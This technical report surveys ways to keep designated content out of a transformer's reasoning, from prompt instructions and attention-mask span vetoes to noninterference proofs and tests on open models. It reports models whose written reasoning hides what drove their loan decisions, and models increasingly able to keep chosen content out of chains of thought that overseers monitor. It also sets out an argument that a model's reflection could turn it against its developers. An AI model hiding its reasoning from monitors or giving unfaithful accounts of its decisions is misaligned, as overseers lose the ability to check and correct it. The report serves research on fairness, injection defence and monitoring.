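# Keeping designated content out of a transformer's reasoning: attention masks, activation edits and their limits

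## What does it mean for a model to reason without a piece of content?

A large language model is a program that continues text. It takes in a context (instructions, documents and the conversation so far) and computes what comes next, one small piece at a time. By default, anything in the context or learned in training can affect the result. Researchers have tried several ways to make a model compute as if a particular piece of content were absent, even though the text is still in the context or the knowledge is still in the model. This report uses "designated content" to mean the passage, concept or knowledge that the model's reasoning should not use.

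A model that reads web pages or emails may come across text that an outsider planted to give it orders (prompt injection), and its operator wants that text to have no effect on what the model does. A law firm may run one assistant for several clients whose confidential information must be kept separate. A bank may want loan decisions that do not depend on the applicant's religion. Russinovich (2026) acknowledges in *What the Model Cannot See* that deleting the text first is simpler in such cases, wherever one trusted step can do it. Blocking the text inside the model makes sense when the document has to stay whole for human readers, or when different requests may use different parts of it.

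Deletion doesn't help with hazardous knowledge that the model learned in training. Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, want hard limits on such knowledge in every context, including when someone deliberately tries to elicit it.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. The model first cuts its context into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. That vector is the start of the residual stream at the token's position: a running total that every layer reads from and adds to. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, write a layer as two additions, one by attention and one by a feed-forward network:

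$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{FF}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the stream after layer $\ell$. After the last layer the model converts the vector at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. It turns the logits into probabilities, picks a token, appends it to the context and starts again.

Attention is how one position reads another. Each attention head (a layer has many, working in parallel) computes three vectors from the stream at each position: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. The head compares the query at position $t$ with the keys at positions up to and including $t$, and a function called the softmax turns the comparisons into weights that add up to one:

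$$a_{t,s} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_s/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{r \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_r/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad \text{output}_t = \sum_{s \le t} a_{t,s}\, v_s$$

The number $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. If three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their weights are about 67%, 24% and 9%. Lowering the second score to −5 reduces that token's weight to 0.08%, which still lets some of its content through. Setting the score to minus infinity makes the weight exactly zero, and the other two rise to 88% and 12%. A hard mask is a rule that sets chosen scores to minus infinity. Every transformer that generates text from left to right already uses one to keep each token from attending to later tokens.

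The feed-forward network, by contrast, applies the same transformation to each position separately and moves no information between positions. According to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, these networks hold about two-thirds of a model's parameters. Barez and colleagues report that they often retrieve facts.

In a pure transformer, attention is the only operation that moves information between positions, so it is the operation to interrupt when isolating a passage. However, some recent models also have recurrent layers, which pass a running state from token to token, and a mask on attention does not block that state. Information can also leave the network as text and come back in, because each token the model writes becomes input for everything it writes afterwards.

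This loop matters because many models write a chain of thought, a stretch of reasoning text, before they answer. That text is more output rather than a record of the computation that produced it, which may have used information the text leaves out.

The last part is the KV cache, which stores the keys and values of earlier tokens so the model doesn't have to recompute them. From the second layer up, a token's entry may also contain information from the text before it. A passage early in a document can therefore leave traces in the cache entries of every later sentence.

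### A passage, a concept, or knowledge in the weights

For example, a loan file lists an applicant's income, debts and repayment history, and one marked sentence gives the applicant's religion. The bank wants the model to decide without the religion. This could mean at least three things.

On the narrowest reading, the designated content is the sentence itself. It occupies a marked span of consecutive tokens, so a hard mask can target those positions.

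The bank may instead mean the applicant's religion wherever it turns up, in which case the designated content is a concept. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information identifiable across different contexts. The applicant's name or a line about volunteer work at a temple may suggest a religion, and both lie outside the marked sentence. A concept may be recognisable by a pattern in the activations, the numbers that flow through the model as it runs, rather than by its position in the text. Researchers often look for this pattern as a single direction in the residual stream. Barez and colleagues warn that even when a direction is found to control a concept, the model may have other ways of representing it.

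The third reading concerns the model's knowledge, such as which names go with which faiths, or claims in the training data about the creditworthiness of their members. This knowledge is spread across many of the model's weights and does not appear in the activations until a prompt draws on it. Siddiqui and colleagues distinguish suppressing such knowledge, so that it does not show in normal use, from removing it. Many methods only suppress it. Even unlearning, which tries to undo the effect of chosen training data, can leave traces from which the knowledge re-emerges, and a model may infer missing facts from harmless ones that remain.

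### Four standards of not using the content

"The model did not use the applicant's religion" can mean any of the following, roughly from the weakest to the strongest:

1. The model's output does not mention the religion.
2. Probes cannot read the religion from the model's activations. A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to recover one piece of information from those numbers.
3. The answer stays the same when someone changes the religion in the file.
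4. Every activation in the protected part of the computation stays identical when someone changes the religion in the file. This property is noninterference.

The easiest thing to check is whether the model's written reasoning mentions the content, but leaving it out is the weakest evidence that the model reasoned without it. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) reports a test much like the loan-file example. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 was given 2,500 synthetic loan applications in paired versions that differed in the applicant's religious affiliation. It approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. The gap is modest, but random variation would flip decisions about equally often in both directions, and these flips favored one direction too consistently to be chance. In the cases where the decision flipped, the reasoning cited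 religion only 12.4% of the time. In its chain of thought for one pair with identical finances, the model described the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern in one version and as outweighed by good credit in the other.

Arcuschin and colleagues counted reasoning only if it cited religion as a ground for the decision, not if it merely repeated the applicant's affiliation. A hiring experiment in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) checked for any mention of race or gender. Both attributes affected the models' interview rates, but keyword searches and a second model's reading found no justification that mentioned either.

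A probe can detect content in a model's activations even when the model's output doesn't reveal it. Russinovich fine-tuned several models to ignore any text between two markers, to study how a tampered model might hide information from its users. One of them, a four-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3, answered questions as if the marked text were missing. A probe on its last layer still recovered the hidden content 57% of the time, compared with 2.5% for guessing. If the religion in the loan file were marked this way, such a model would report that the file gives no religion, though a probe could still recover it from the activations.

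When Russinovich's training method also penalised attention into the marked text, the probe's score on the same model fell to 2.7%. He then replaced the hidden text with random tokens of equal length, and the logits changed on all 40 documents he tried. Across the three models he tested this way, the change was 14 to 23 times smaller than in the original models, but it never reached zero. A probe at chance shows only that this kind of probe found nothing at this position. With an early version of another of his models, OLMo-32B, probes were at chance, but a judge model still found hidden facts in 8.2% of its answers, compared with 4.9% when a hard mask cut off the text. Russinovich's measurements suggest that OLMo stores the content in a form that a linear probe cannot detect.

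Conversely, a model may carry a perfectly readable trace of the religion through every layer without using it in the decision. The probe standard tests whether the information is present, while the unchanged-answer standard tests whether the model uses it, which is what matters to the bank. Meeting one standard does not guarantee meeting the other.

Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, measure this by comparing a model's answer with that of a fresh copy that never received the information, which is impossible with a human judge. They took 65 yes-or-no decisions about a person, such as loans and promotions, wrote each one for two genders and four racial groups, and compared the answers with those to a version that gave neither attribute. On average, the gap between the logits for "yes" and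 "no" shifted by 1.34 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, and by 3.85 in OpenAI's GPT-4.1. A shift of 3.85 multiplies or divides the odds of a "yes" by about 47. A model that was sure enough to begin with would still give the same verdict, so anyone applying this standard must say whether "the answer" means the decision or the probabilities behind it. They must also choose which changes to the input to test, and the result covers only those.

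Noninterference removes both choices. The idea is older than language models: Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, introduced it for computers that several people share. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does has any effect on what the second group sees. To make this exact, they take any sequence of commands $w$, strike out every command that came from group $G$, and call what remains $p_G(w)$. Then $G$ does not interfere with $G'$ if

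$$\mathrm{out}_u(w) = \mathrm{out}_u(p_G(w)) \quad \text{for every sequence } w \text{ and every user } u \text{ in } G',$$

where $\mathrm{out}_u$ is what user $u$ sees at the end.

Russinovich carries the definition over to a marked span. Let $x$ and $x'$ be any two contexts of the same length that differ only inside the span $S$. Noninterference requires

$$h_\ell^t(x) = h_\ell^t(x') \quad \text{for every layer } \ell \text{ and every position } t \text{ outside } S.$$

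This version uses substitution instead of Goguen and Meseguer's deletion, because deleting tokens would shift the positions of everything after them. The guarantee therefore covers the content of the span but not its length or position. "Hindu" and "Seventh-day Adventist" may take up different numbers of tokens, and the difference could reveal something about the content unless the operator pads every such passage to a fixed size.

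Noninterference must hold for "any two contexts", and no finite set of trials can cover every possible substitution, so it has to follow from how the computation is built. One way to guarantee it is the span veto, a hard mask at every layer and head that stops all tokens outside the span from attending to tokens inside it. When Russinovich repeated the random-token test with the veto in place, the logits did not change on any of the 40 documents. If the activations outside the span cannot vary with its content, no probe on them can recover that content and no answer computed from them can depend on it.

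Noninterference may still guarantee less than the bank wants. Goguen and Meseguer state that their approach does not address a user who infers forbidden information from permitted information. In the loan file, the applicant's name and the line about the temple are permitted, but they are proxies for religion. A model that cannot read the marked sentence may infer the applicant's religion from them and count it for or against the applicant without violating noninterference.

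The definition is also hard to apply to the other two kinds of content. Testing it on religion as a concept would mean rewriting an applicant's file for someone of another faith and deciding whether to change the name, volunteer work and neighbourhood too. Testing it on knowledge in the weights would require a comparison with a model that never learned that knowledge, and such a model would differ in other ways as well. For these two kinds of content, researchers mostly use the standards based on probes and answers.

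### Thoughts that would undo a model's alignment

A more speculative motive comes from work on alignment, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Alignment researcher James Lucassen notes that a system's alignment may or may not survive if it examines its own values, notices conflicts among them and tries to resolve them. Most practical methods do not aim for alignment that would survive such reflection. Lucassen thinks this is probably the right choice, because values that hold up under unlimited reflection look very hard to specify. But it means that some thoughts would turn such a system against its developers' intentions, and somebody has to keep those "forbidden thoughts" from occurring.

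He gives a four-step argument for why they might occur. Long tasks require what he calls stepping back, which means dropping an approach that isn't working and returning to the larger goal to pick another. Because this ability is useful in every domain and at every level of a plan, training exercises it constantly, and it will probably generalise widely.

The third step concerns the form that reflection would take. *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (Lucassen, Henry and colleagues, 2024) proposes a rule that an efficient planner would come to approximate: step back exactly when rebuilding the plan from some higher point, with everything now known, would change what the system does next. Stepping back earlier wastes time rederiving the same plan, and stepping back later wastes time on a plan the system would have dropped. The rule also applies to items at the top of the plan,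 such as "do what the developers ask". If the system would abandon that item on reflection, reconsidering it would change what the system does next, so under the rule the system should reconsider it. The fourth step is that reflection greatly changes the system's values, because trained values are partly conflicting habits and making them consistent can lead far from where they began.

Lucassen seriously doubts this. All four steps have to hold, and he considers any chain that long fragile. He is wary of inferring what an AI must be like from human psychology. People also look like a counterexample, since they change tactics all day but seldom ask whether their career serves their deeper aims. One reader replied that life plans rarely fail outright, whereas difficult research constantly fails and forces the researcher to reconsider at higher and higher levels. Lucassen accepted that this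 weakened the comparison.

The evidence so far is thin. Lucassen and colleagues had GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 solve quadratic equations, started them on a method that could not work, and interrupted them at intervals to ask whether they should switch. A separate experiment tested for unstable preferences. The more capable model stepped back in line with the rule more often, but its preferences were also less stable. This trend comes from only two models, both long since superseded.

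If the argument is right, the hardest kind of blocking is needed. A forbidden thought is a concept with no fixed span of text, and nobody can mark it beforehand because the model would produce it while working. Lucassen also expected that a capable system might find ways around a block on its reasoning, and proposed testing for this.

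## Is it enough to tell the model to leave the content out?

The simplest way to keep a model from using something is to tell it not to. The bank in the loan example could add "Do not consider the applicant's religion" to the prompt. This requires no access to the model's internals, and similar instructions can cover a passage, a concept or a piece of knowledge. But an instruction is only more text in the context, which the model processes alongside the forbidden content, and nothing in the architecture enforces it.

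### Keeping a word out of the chain of thought

In *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought*, Chen, McCarthy and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can follow such instructions while they reason. Their benchmark, CoT-Control, has over 13,000 tasks. Each pairs a problem from an existing test, such as a hard science question or a software bug, with one instruction about the chain of thought. Some instructions forbid a word that the problem naturally calls for, such as "chromosome" in a genetics question. Others require the model to add something, such as a given word after every sentence, or to change its style, for instance by using only lowercase letters. The score is the share of chains of thought that follow the instruction.

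The researchers wanted low scores because developers read chains of thought to catch misbehaviour, and a model that can choose what appears there could hide things from them. An operator who wants content left out would want high scores, but can use the same measurements.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the instructions in 2.7% of its chains of thought, compared with 61.9% of its final answers. A later version of the paper's abstract gives 5% for the same model. The wording suggests that 2.7% covers every type of instruction in the benchmark, while 5% covers only instructions like the one about "chromosome". If so, 5% is the better guide to whether this model could leave a word out of its reasoning. DeepSeek R1 scored 0.1% overall, and GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, scored 4.6%. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*,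 reports that none of the current frontier models tested exceeded 15.4%. An older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did much better than its successors.

The models often wrote in the chain of thought that they were breaking the instruction and then kept breaking it, so the failure did not come from misunderstanding the task.

Larger models complied somewhat more often, though the gains shrank as size increased. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, reduced compliance. Over one such training run, the score of a seven-billion-parameter OLMo model fell by more than a factor of ten. Compliance also fell when models reasoned for longer. Part of that drop must be arithmetic, because a single slip makes the whole chain noncompliant. A model that obeys in 99% of its sentences would get through ten sentences without a slip about 90% of the time, but 300 sentences only about 5%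 of the time.

However, a model's overall score is a poor guide to how well it leaves words out. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis, 2026) compared twelve models on eight instructions, six about adding text or changing style and two about avoiding words. Models that did well on one of the six tended to do well on the other five (average correlation 0.61), and those that did well on one avoidance task tended to do well on the other (0.74). The average correlation between the two groups of instructions was −0.29, so if anything, models that were better at adding text or changing style were worse at avoiding words.

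Many of the failures on the other tasks come from a fixed habit of opening, which has little to do with whether a model can hold back a concept. Two of the open models began almost every chain of thought with "Okay", whatever the instruction, which breaks an instruction to write in capitals at the first token.

### Compliance has risen sharply

OpenAI has reported CoT-Control scores in its system cards, the documents it publishes about the testing of new models, since GPT-5.4. Because long chains are harder to control, it compares models at a fixed length. The length differs from card to card, so the percentages in this table are comparable only within a row:

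| Length of the chain of thought | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.4 Thinking | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 characters | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.2% | – | – |
| About 5,000 tokens | – | 0.7% | 0.4% | 1.3% | – |
| 750 to 1,250 tokens | – | – | 1.7% | 16.1% | 60.9% |

The first row comes from OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5, when control still seemed to be declining with each new model. The second comes from the GPT-5.6 card, for which OpenAI left out one type of instruction. For the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI used only the question-answering tasks and found the increase across all eight types of instruction it reports. The March finding that models can barely do this therefore no longer holds for the strongest models, at least when they reason briefly.

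A chain of thought that follows the instruction may prove little about whether the model left the content out. In one example from the GPT-6 Astra card, models were asked which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told to think about anything else. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both discussed the instruction and then named a candidate. GPT-6 Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and a mug near a window, and then answered correctly. The name appears nowhere in its reasoning, so the model must have retrieved it somewhere in its activations.

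This question tested recall, which a model can do without writing any steps. For tasks that do need written reasoning, OpenAI found no sign that GPT-6 Astra could do that reasoning while writing unrelated text. An operator who forbids content that the model needs for a long derivation should therefore expect either a visible violation or a worse answer. But the model may be able to use a single fact, such as an applicant's religion, without writing anything about it.

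A small single-author pilot experiment tested whether a model's reasoning moves away from a concept when the model avoids the word for it. The author gave 150 CoT-Control questions to GPT-OSS-120B and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super and told them to avoid a word central to each question. Nemotron used the word or a synonym every time, while GPT-OSS avoided both in 14 cases. The author then replaced the word and its close synonyms with a placeholder and used a separate model to measure each sentence's distance in meaning from the forbidden concept. The closest sentence was at a distance of about 0.78 in the 14 compliant chains and 0.65 in the others, compared with an average of about 0.9 for sentences that did not touch the concept. The author concluded that the models were still thinking about the concept when they avoided the word.

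Chen, the first author of CoT-Control, objected that the forbidden words were central to the questions, so any correct reasoning would come close to them in meaning. The pilot's author replied that forbidding an irrelevant word produced no such dip. That doesn't rule out Chen's explanation, because an irrelevant word is far from the question to begin with. The pilot also compared the closest sentence in each chain with an average, and the closest of many sentences will nearly always be nearer than average. Its results are suggestive at best, and it measured only text, so it doesn't show whether the concept persists in the model's activations.

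### How a model holds back a word

*Forbidden Facts* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) was an early study of how a model internally handles an instruction to leave a word out. Llama 2, an open model from Meta, had to complete statements such as "The Golden Gate Bridge is in the state of" without using one forbidden word. Judged by output alone, the instruction worked very well. The odds of the model giving the right answer were on average more than 1,000 times lower when that answer was forbidden than when a wrong one was.

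To find out which parts of the model did this, they split its final residual stream into 1,057 contributions: the initial word vector, 1,024 attention heads and 32 feed-forward networks. They then inserted contributions from runs where the right answer was forbidden into runs where a wrong one was. Thirty-five of these contributions were enough to reproduce the full suppression. The ten most important heads put about 20% of their attention on the forbidden word in the instruction, compared with under 1% for the remaining heads, and they typically lowered the score of whatever word they attended to.

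So in this model, the heads suppressed the forbidden word by attending to it and making it a less likely output. They also attended to it more when it was the right answer, which suggests that the model had at least partly worked out the answer before suppressing it, rather than reasoning as if the fact were absent.

The mechanism's 35 parts also worked in different ways, and the researchers could not fully explain the attention of even one suppressing head. Some heads reacted to the wrong word, so a mention of California elsewhere in the prompt could make the model suppress "California" when the instruction forbade something else. Llama 2 is a weak model by present standards, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that stronger models may have simpler mechanisms. Their result is best read as an example of how an instruction can keep content out of the output while the model still uses it internally.

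### The white bear study

People told not to think about a white bear tend to think about it more. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, looked for something similar in three small open models: Llama-3.1-8B, on which they ran most of the experiments, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B-IT. They chose 17 concepts, among them knives, passwords and self-harm, and wrote 136 prompts such as "Describe an arctic environment." Each prompt came in five versions:

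- with nothing added
- with a request to include a white bear
- with an order not to mention a white bear
- with an order not to mention or allude to "a large white mammal living in arctic regions"
- with an order not to mention something unrelated, such as flowers

They trained linear probes to recognise each concept at every layer and excluded any forbidden-concept run in which the model named the concept anyway. A probe's score runs from 0 to 1, and a higher score means a clearer trace of the concept. These are the averages when the order described the concept without naming it:

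| Model | Concept absent | Concept forbidden | Concept requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.14 | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.09 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| Gemma-7B-IT | 0.13 | 0.54 | 0.71 |

In all three models, forbidding a concept left a much stronger trace of it than never mentioning it, but a weaker one than asking for it. Ramnauth and Scassellati therefore do not claim to have found the full human effect, in which trying to suppress a thought makes it stronger than usual.

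The order does not hold at every layer. When the probes read only the last token, the largest effect in Llama came at layer 3, where the score was 0.67 for a forbidden concept, 0.37 for a requested one and 0.39 for an absent one. The probe was probably responding to the wording, because it rated a requested concept below an absent one, although the result resembles the white bear effect. "Do not mention white bear" ends with the concept's name, while "Include white bear in the description" has three more words after the name.

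A more general problem is that a prohibition has to identify what it prohibits. If the prompt contains the words "white bear", a probe should find a white bear in the activations, so finding one isn't evidence about whether the model can suppress the concept. The version that only describes the animal was meant to address this, and it does rule out the possibility that the probes simply detect the name. But the description "a large white mammal living in arctic regions" still supplies the concept, because it makes a reader think of a polar bear, and a competent language model will represent one too.

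A cleaner test would put the white bear in a passage the model has to read anyway, and compare the activations with and without an order to ignore it. The study instead measures the effect of adding a prohibition to a prompt that had not raised the subject. This matters for the bank because a standing instruction to disregard religion would introduce religion into files that never mention it.

On average, the model gave the concept's tokens slightly less attention when the prompt forbade the concept (about 1.0%) than when the prompt requested it (1.2%). But some heads in the middle layers gave those tokens more attention when the concept was forbidden, one of them by nearly seven percentage points. These may be heads that check for the forbidden word, like those in Llama 2, but the researchers did not switch them off to see what they do.

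Ramnauth and Scassellati also report that forbidden concepts leak into the output, although none of the outputs in their results for prohibitions named the concept. That may be simply because they excluded runs that did. Their results cover 375 and 380 outputs for the two kinds of prohibition, compared with 408 for each other condition.

They then measured how similar in meaning the outputs were to the forbidden concept. Similarity averaged 0.284 when the prompt forbade the concept and 0.275 when the prompt did not mention it, a small but statistically significant difference. But similarity was higher still, at 0.299, when the prompt forbade something unrelated, such as flowers instead of white bears. It is therefore hard to see the small increase as evidence that the forbidden concept was leaking through. The probe results are much stronger than the leakage results.

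### Telling Claude not to think about aquariums

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) avoids part of the problem by measuring elsewhere, on the tokens the model writes. Lindsey asked Anthropic's Claude models to write out a given sentence and, while doing so, either to think or not to think about an unrelated word such as "aquariums". Neither the word nor a description of it appears in the written sentence, so any trace of aquariums there must have come from the instruction or arisen as the model wrote.

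For each word, he computed a concept vector, a direction in the residual stream, by comparing the model's activations on a prompt about the word with its activations on other prompts. He then measured how closely the activations lined up with that direction, using the vectors of unrelated words as a baseline.

All the models represented the word more strongly when told to think about it than when told not to, but in most of them the representation stayed above the baseline even when they were told not to. The difference was much smaller, or absent, between positive and negative sentences that contained the word but gave no instruction, such as "I don't often think about aquariums", so the negative instruction did have some effect.

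The trace also changed with depth. In the older Claude 3 models, it was still above the baseline at the last layer, just before the model outputs a token. In Claude Opus 4.1, the most recent model Lindsey tested, it had faded to the baseline by that layer. Lindsey interprets this as a representation that is present internally but has effectively no influence on what the model writes. That is reasonable for a dictated sentence, which leaves the model nothing to decide. In a loan decision, though, later tokens could still attend to the trace from the middle layers through the KV cache, and it could affect the verdict even if the model never came close to writing the word.

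### Which standards an instruction can meet

An instruction can often, but not reliably, meet the first of the four standards introduced earlier, that the output does not mention the content. Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke more than a third of the instructions about its final answers, although that figure includes instructions about style. Control of the chain of thought used to be far worse but is improving quickly, so the absence of the content from the reasoning is an even weaker sign that the model did not use it.

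The second standard requires that probes cannot find the content. Despite the confounds, the white bear study and Lindsey's experiment are both evidence that an instruction does not meet this standard. An instruction is unlikely to meet it, since a model that checks its words against a prohibition needs some representation of what the prohibition covers.

None of these experiments tests the third standard, that the answer stays the same when the content changes. An instruction might meet that standard for a particular model and kind of file. It might also make the model overcorrect, much as Llama 2 suppressed a word that nobody had forbidden, and favour the applicants it was supposed to treat neutrally.

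An instruction cannot achieve noninterference, the fourth standard. It can change the queries and keys, and so lower the marked sentence's attention scores, but only a change to the attention computation can set those scores to minus infinity.

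## Can an attention mask stop marked text from influencing the rest of the computation?

An attention mask can do this exactly, provided that it closes every route out of the marked text. The span veto, which Russinovich published in October 2026, does so by adding one rule to the mask that a transformer already uses. Let $S$ be the set of positions in the marked span. Before the softmax, every head in every layer adds the following term to each attention score:

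$$M_{t,s} = \begin{cases} -\infty & \text{if } t \notin S \text{ and } s \in S \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $t$ is the position doing the reading and $s$ is the position it would read.

In the loan file, the tokens of the sentence about religion can still attend to one another and to everything before them. All later tokens, including the question and each word of the model's answer, can attend to the whole file except that sentence. Information can therefore flow into the marked span but not out of it. The rule has no effect on documents without a marked span.

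### Why masking only the answer is not enough

If a mask blocks attention to the marked text only from the position where the model produces its answer, the text can still influence the answer through other tokens that have already attended to it.

A toy transformer with two layers processes three tokens, B, C and D, in that order. B is inside the marked span, and C and D come after it. Each token's residual stream is a single number, and attention adds to it the average of all the numbers the token may read, including its own. C starts at 2 and D at 4. The mask stops D from reading B in both layers but lets C read B.

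- If B is 8, C reads B in the first layer and becomes 2 + 5 = 7. D reads only C and itself, and becomes 4 + 3 = 7. In the second layer D reads C's new value and ends at 7 + 7 = 14.
- If B is 20, C becomes 2 + 11 = 13 in the first layer, while D is again 7. In the second layer D ends at 7 + 10 = 17.

D never reads B, but its final value still depends on B because information passes from B to C and then from C to D. Under the span veto, C cannot read B either, so C becomes 2 + 2 = 4 and D ends at 12.5 whatever B is.

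The example also shows why the mask has to start at the first layer. If it started at the second, C would already hold a mixture of B's number and its own, and no mask could separate them. The mask must also cover every head, because a single unmasked head could let the same information through.

Huynh, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Back to the Question*, found evidence of such a detour in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model that turns images into tokens and processes them together with text. The researchers gave it a question about one image along with five irrelevant images. The position that produces the answer paid little direct attention to any image, averaging 3.6% without the irrelevant images and 5.1% with them. But the question's tokens gave most of their image attention to the irrelevant images, and the answer position attended heavily to the question.

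Huynh and colleagues blocked text tokens from attending to the irrelevant images in layers 9 to 17. This corrected 47% of the errors those images had caused and made only 5% of the model's correct answers wrong. A mask that restricted what the images could attend to, but let the question attend to all of them, corrected 10% of the errors and made 57% of the correct answers wrong. Telling the model which image to use recovered only 2.3 of the 13.1 percentage points of accuracy lost to the irrelevant images, while removing those images recovered all 13.1.

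Well before the span veto, researchers were setting attention scores to minus infinity to find out where information flows in a model. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) called their version attention knockout in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They had two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, complete sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by" (the answer is Apple). They then stopped the last position from reading the subject, "Beats Music", in a group of neighbouring layers. In the middle and upper layers, this lowered the probability of the model's answer by up to 60%.

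In GPT-2, blocking the last position from reading the earlier tokens of the subject's name usually had little effect as long as it could still read the name's last token. That token had already collected information from the rest of the name, just as C collects it from B. Geva and colleagues acknowledge that information may get past a knockout in earlier layers, and they blocked several layers at once to make this less likely. Some leakage is tolerable in a diagnostic, because an edge is important if cutting it changes the output, even if other routes exist, but leakage would defeat a method meant to exclude the content.

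Researchers still use attention knockout for diagnosis. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) specifies ten kinds of connection to cut, including controls that show whether the damage comes from cutting a particular connection or from cutting any connection in the same layers.

### The proof

Russinovich proves layer by layer, from the bottom up, that the veto gives noninterference. The proof starts with two versions of a context that have the same number of tokens and differ only in the words inside the span.

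Before the first layer, the vector at each position depends only on the token there, so the vectors outside the span are identical in the two versions. Suppose they are still identical after layer $\ell$. In the next layer, the query at an outside position $t$ is computed from the vector at $t$, so it is identical in both versions, as are the keys and values at all other outside positions. The keys and values inside the span differ, but since $\exp(-\infty) = 0$, they get a weight of exactly zero. They also add nothing to the denominator of the softmax, so they cannot change the weights of the other tokens.

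Attention therefore adds the same vector at $t$ in both versions. The feed-forward network works on each position separately, so it also gives the same result. The outside vectors are then identical after layer $\ell+1$ and, by induction, after every later layer.

The same reasoning applies to the text the model writes. The logits for the first new token are identical, so the model picks from identical probabilities. The token it picks then becomes ordinary outside text for the next step.

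### What the proof requires

The masking rule is simple, and the proof is short. The difficulty lies in making sure that a real system meets the proof's conditions.

An attention mask can isolate a marked span only if information has no other way to leave it. Some transformers mix neighbouring tokens before attention. *Forgetting Transformer* (Lin, He and colleagues, 2025) describes one design that blends each token's key and value with those of the token before it. The first token after a span would then carry a trace of the span's last token in its own key, and masking the span's attention scores would not remove it. A KV cache filled while the model could still read the span would also retain its content, which a later mask on the span would not remove.

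Mixture-of-experts models could also let marked text influence other tokens. These models replace the feed-forward network with many smaller networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. Under the usual top-k form of token choice, each token's own vector determines which experts process it, so a marked token doesn't affect where other tokens go. But *Mixture of Experts in Large Language Models* (2025) also describes expert choice, in which each expert takes a fixed number of tokens from the sequence. A marked token could then displace an unmarked one from an expert, changing the unmarked token's computation without any attention between them.

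Execution must also be deterministic and batch-invariant. Computers round intermediate results, so the order of additions can affect the last digits. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Execution is deterministic if repeating the same calculation gives exactly the same bits. Batch invariance is stricter and requires that a request's result not depend on the other requests processed with it. Servers usually process several users' requests together, and *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the software may add numbers in a different order when the batch size changes. The same request can then give slightly different results, even if every calculation is deterministic.

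Fixing the order of additions prevents this, but the software can no longer choose the fastest order for each batch. *IsoMoE* (2026) reports that the deterministic mode of SGLang, a program for serving language models, reduces the throughput of Llama 3 models by up to 52%.

Noninterference holds mathematically without this condition, and most rounding noise has nothing to do with the words in the span. But without the condition, nobody could confirm noninterference by checking that the bits match, because noise and a small leak would look alike. An operator could run the tests in the slow mode and serve users in the fast one, but the tests would then cover different software from what users get. Russinovich ran his tests on the actual serving path.

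Finally, the span's length and position must stay fixed, as the definition of noninterference requires. A tokenizer can also merge characters on either side of a marker into one token that belongs partly to the span. Russinovich put spaces around the markers to prevent this.

### Tests on ten models

Russinovich ran four tests on each of ten open models, which range from 0.5 billion to 120 billion parameters:

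- **Substitution:** he replaced the span's content with other tokens of the same length, and every activation outside the span stayed identical, bit for bit.
- **Attention mass:** the total attention from outside positions to the span was exactly zero.
- **Unmarked documents:** turning the veto on changed nothing when there was no span.
- **Planted facts:** he put eight facts inside spans and asked about them. Without the veto the models recovered all eight, and with it they recovered none and answered "unknown".

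In one news article, only the marked sentence named the type of cancer a boy had. When asked what type it was, Gemma 3 4B under the veto replied that the document mentions a tumour but not the type.

The test with planted facts is the easiest to understand but the weakest. If a leak revealed 5% of hidden facts, eight attempts would miss it about two times out of three. The substitution test is far more sensitive, because even a leak too small to affect any answer would change at least one number in the computation. It covers only the substitutions someone tries, but the proof covers the rest if the software meets its conditions, so the tests are best understood as a check on the software.

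For GPT-OSS-120B, a mixture-of-experts model, the results matched bit for bit only when the system ran all the experts instead of sending each token to a few. This is probably because servers group tokens bound for the same expert. Different words in the span would change the sizes of these groups, and therefore the order in which numbers are added for tokens outside it. The span's content would then affect rounding outside the span, a tiny effect but a violation of exact noninterference. Running every expert avoids the problem but gives up much of the computation that such models are designed to save.

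### Models with recurrent layers

Five of the ten models combine attention with recurrent layers, where there are no attention scores to mask. Lin and He's team give a simple form of such a layer. It keeps a running state $R$, which it updates at each token:

$$R_t = f_t\,R_{t-1} + v_t\,\phi(k_t)^\top$$

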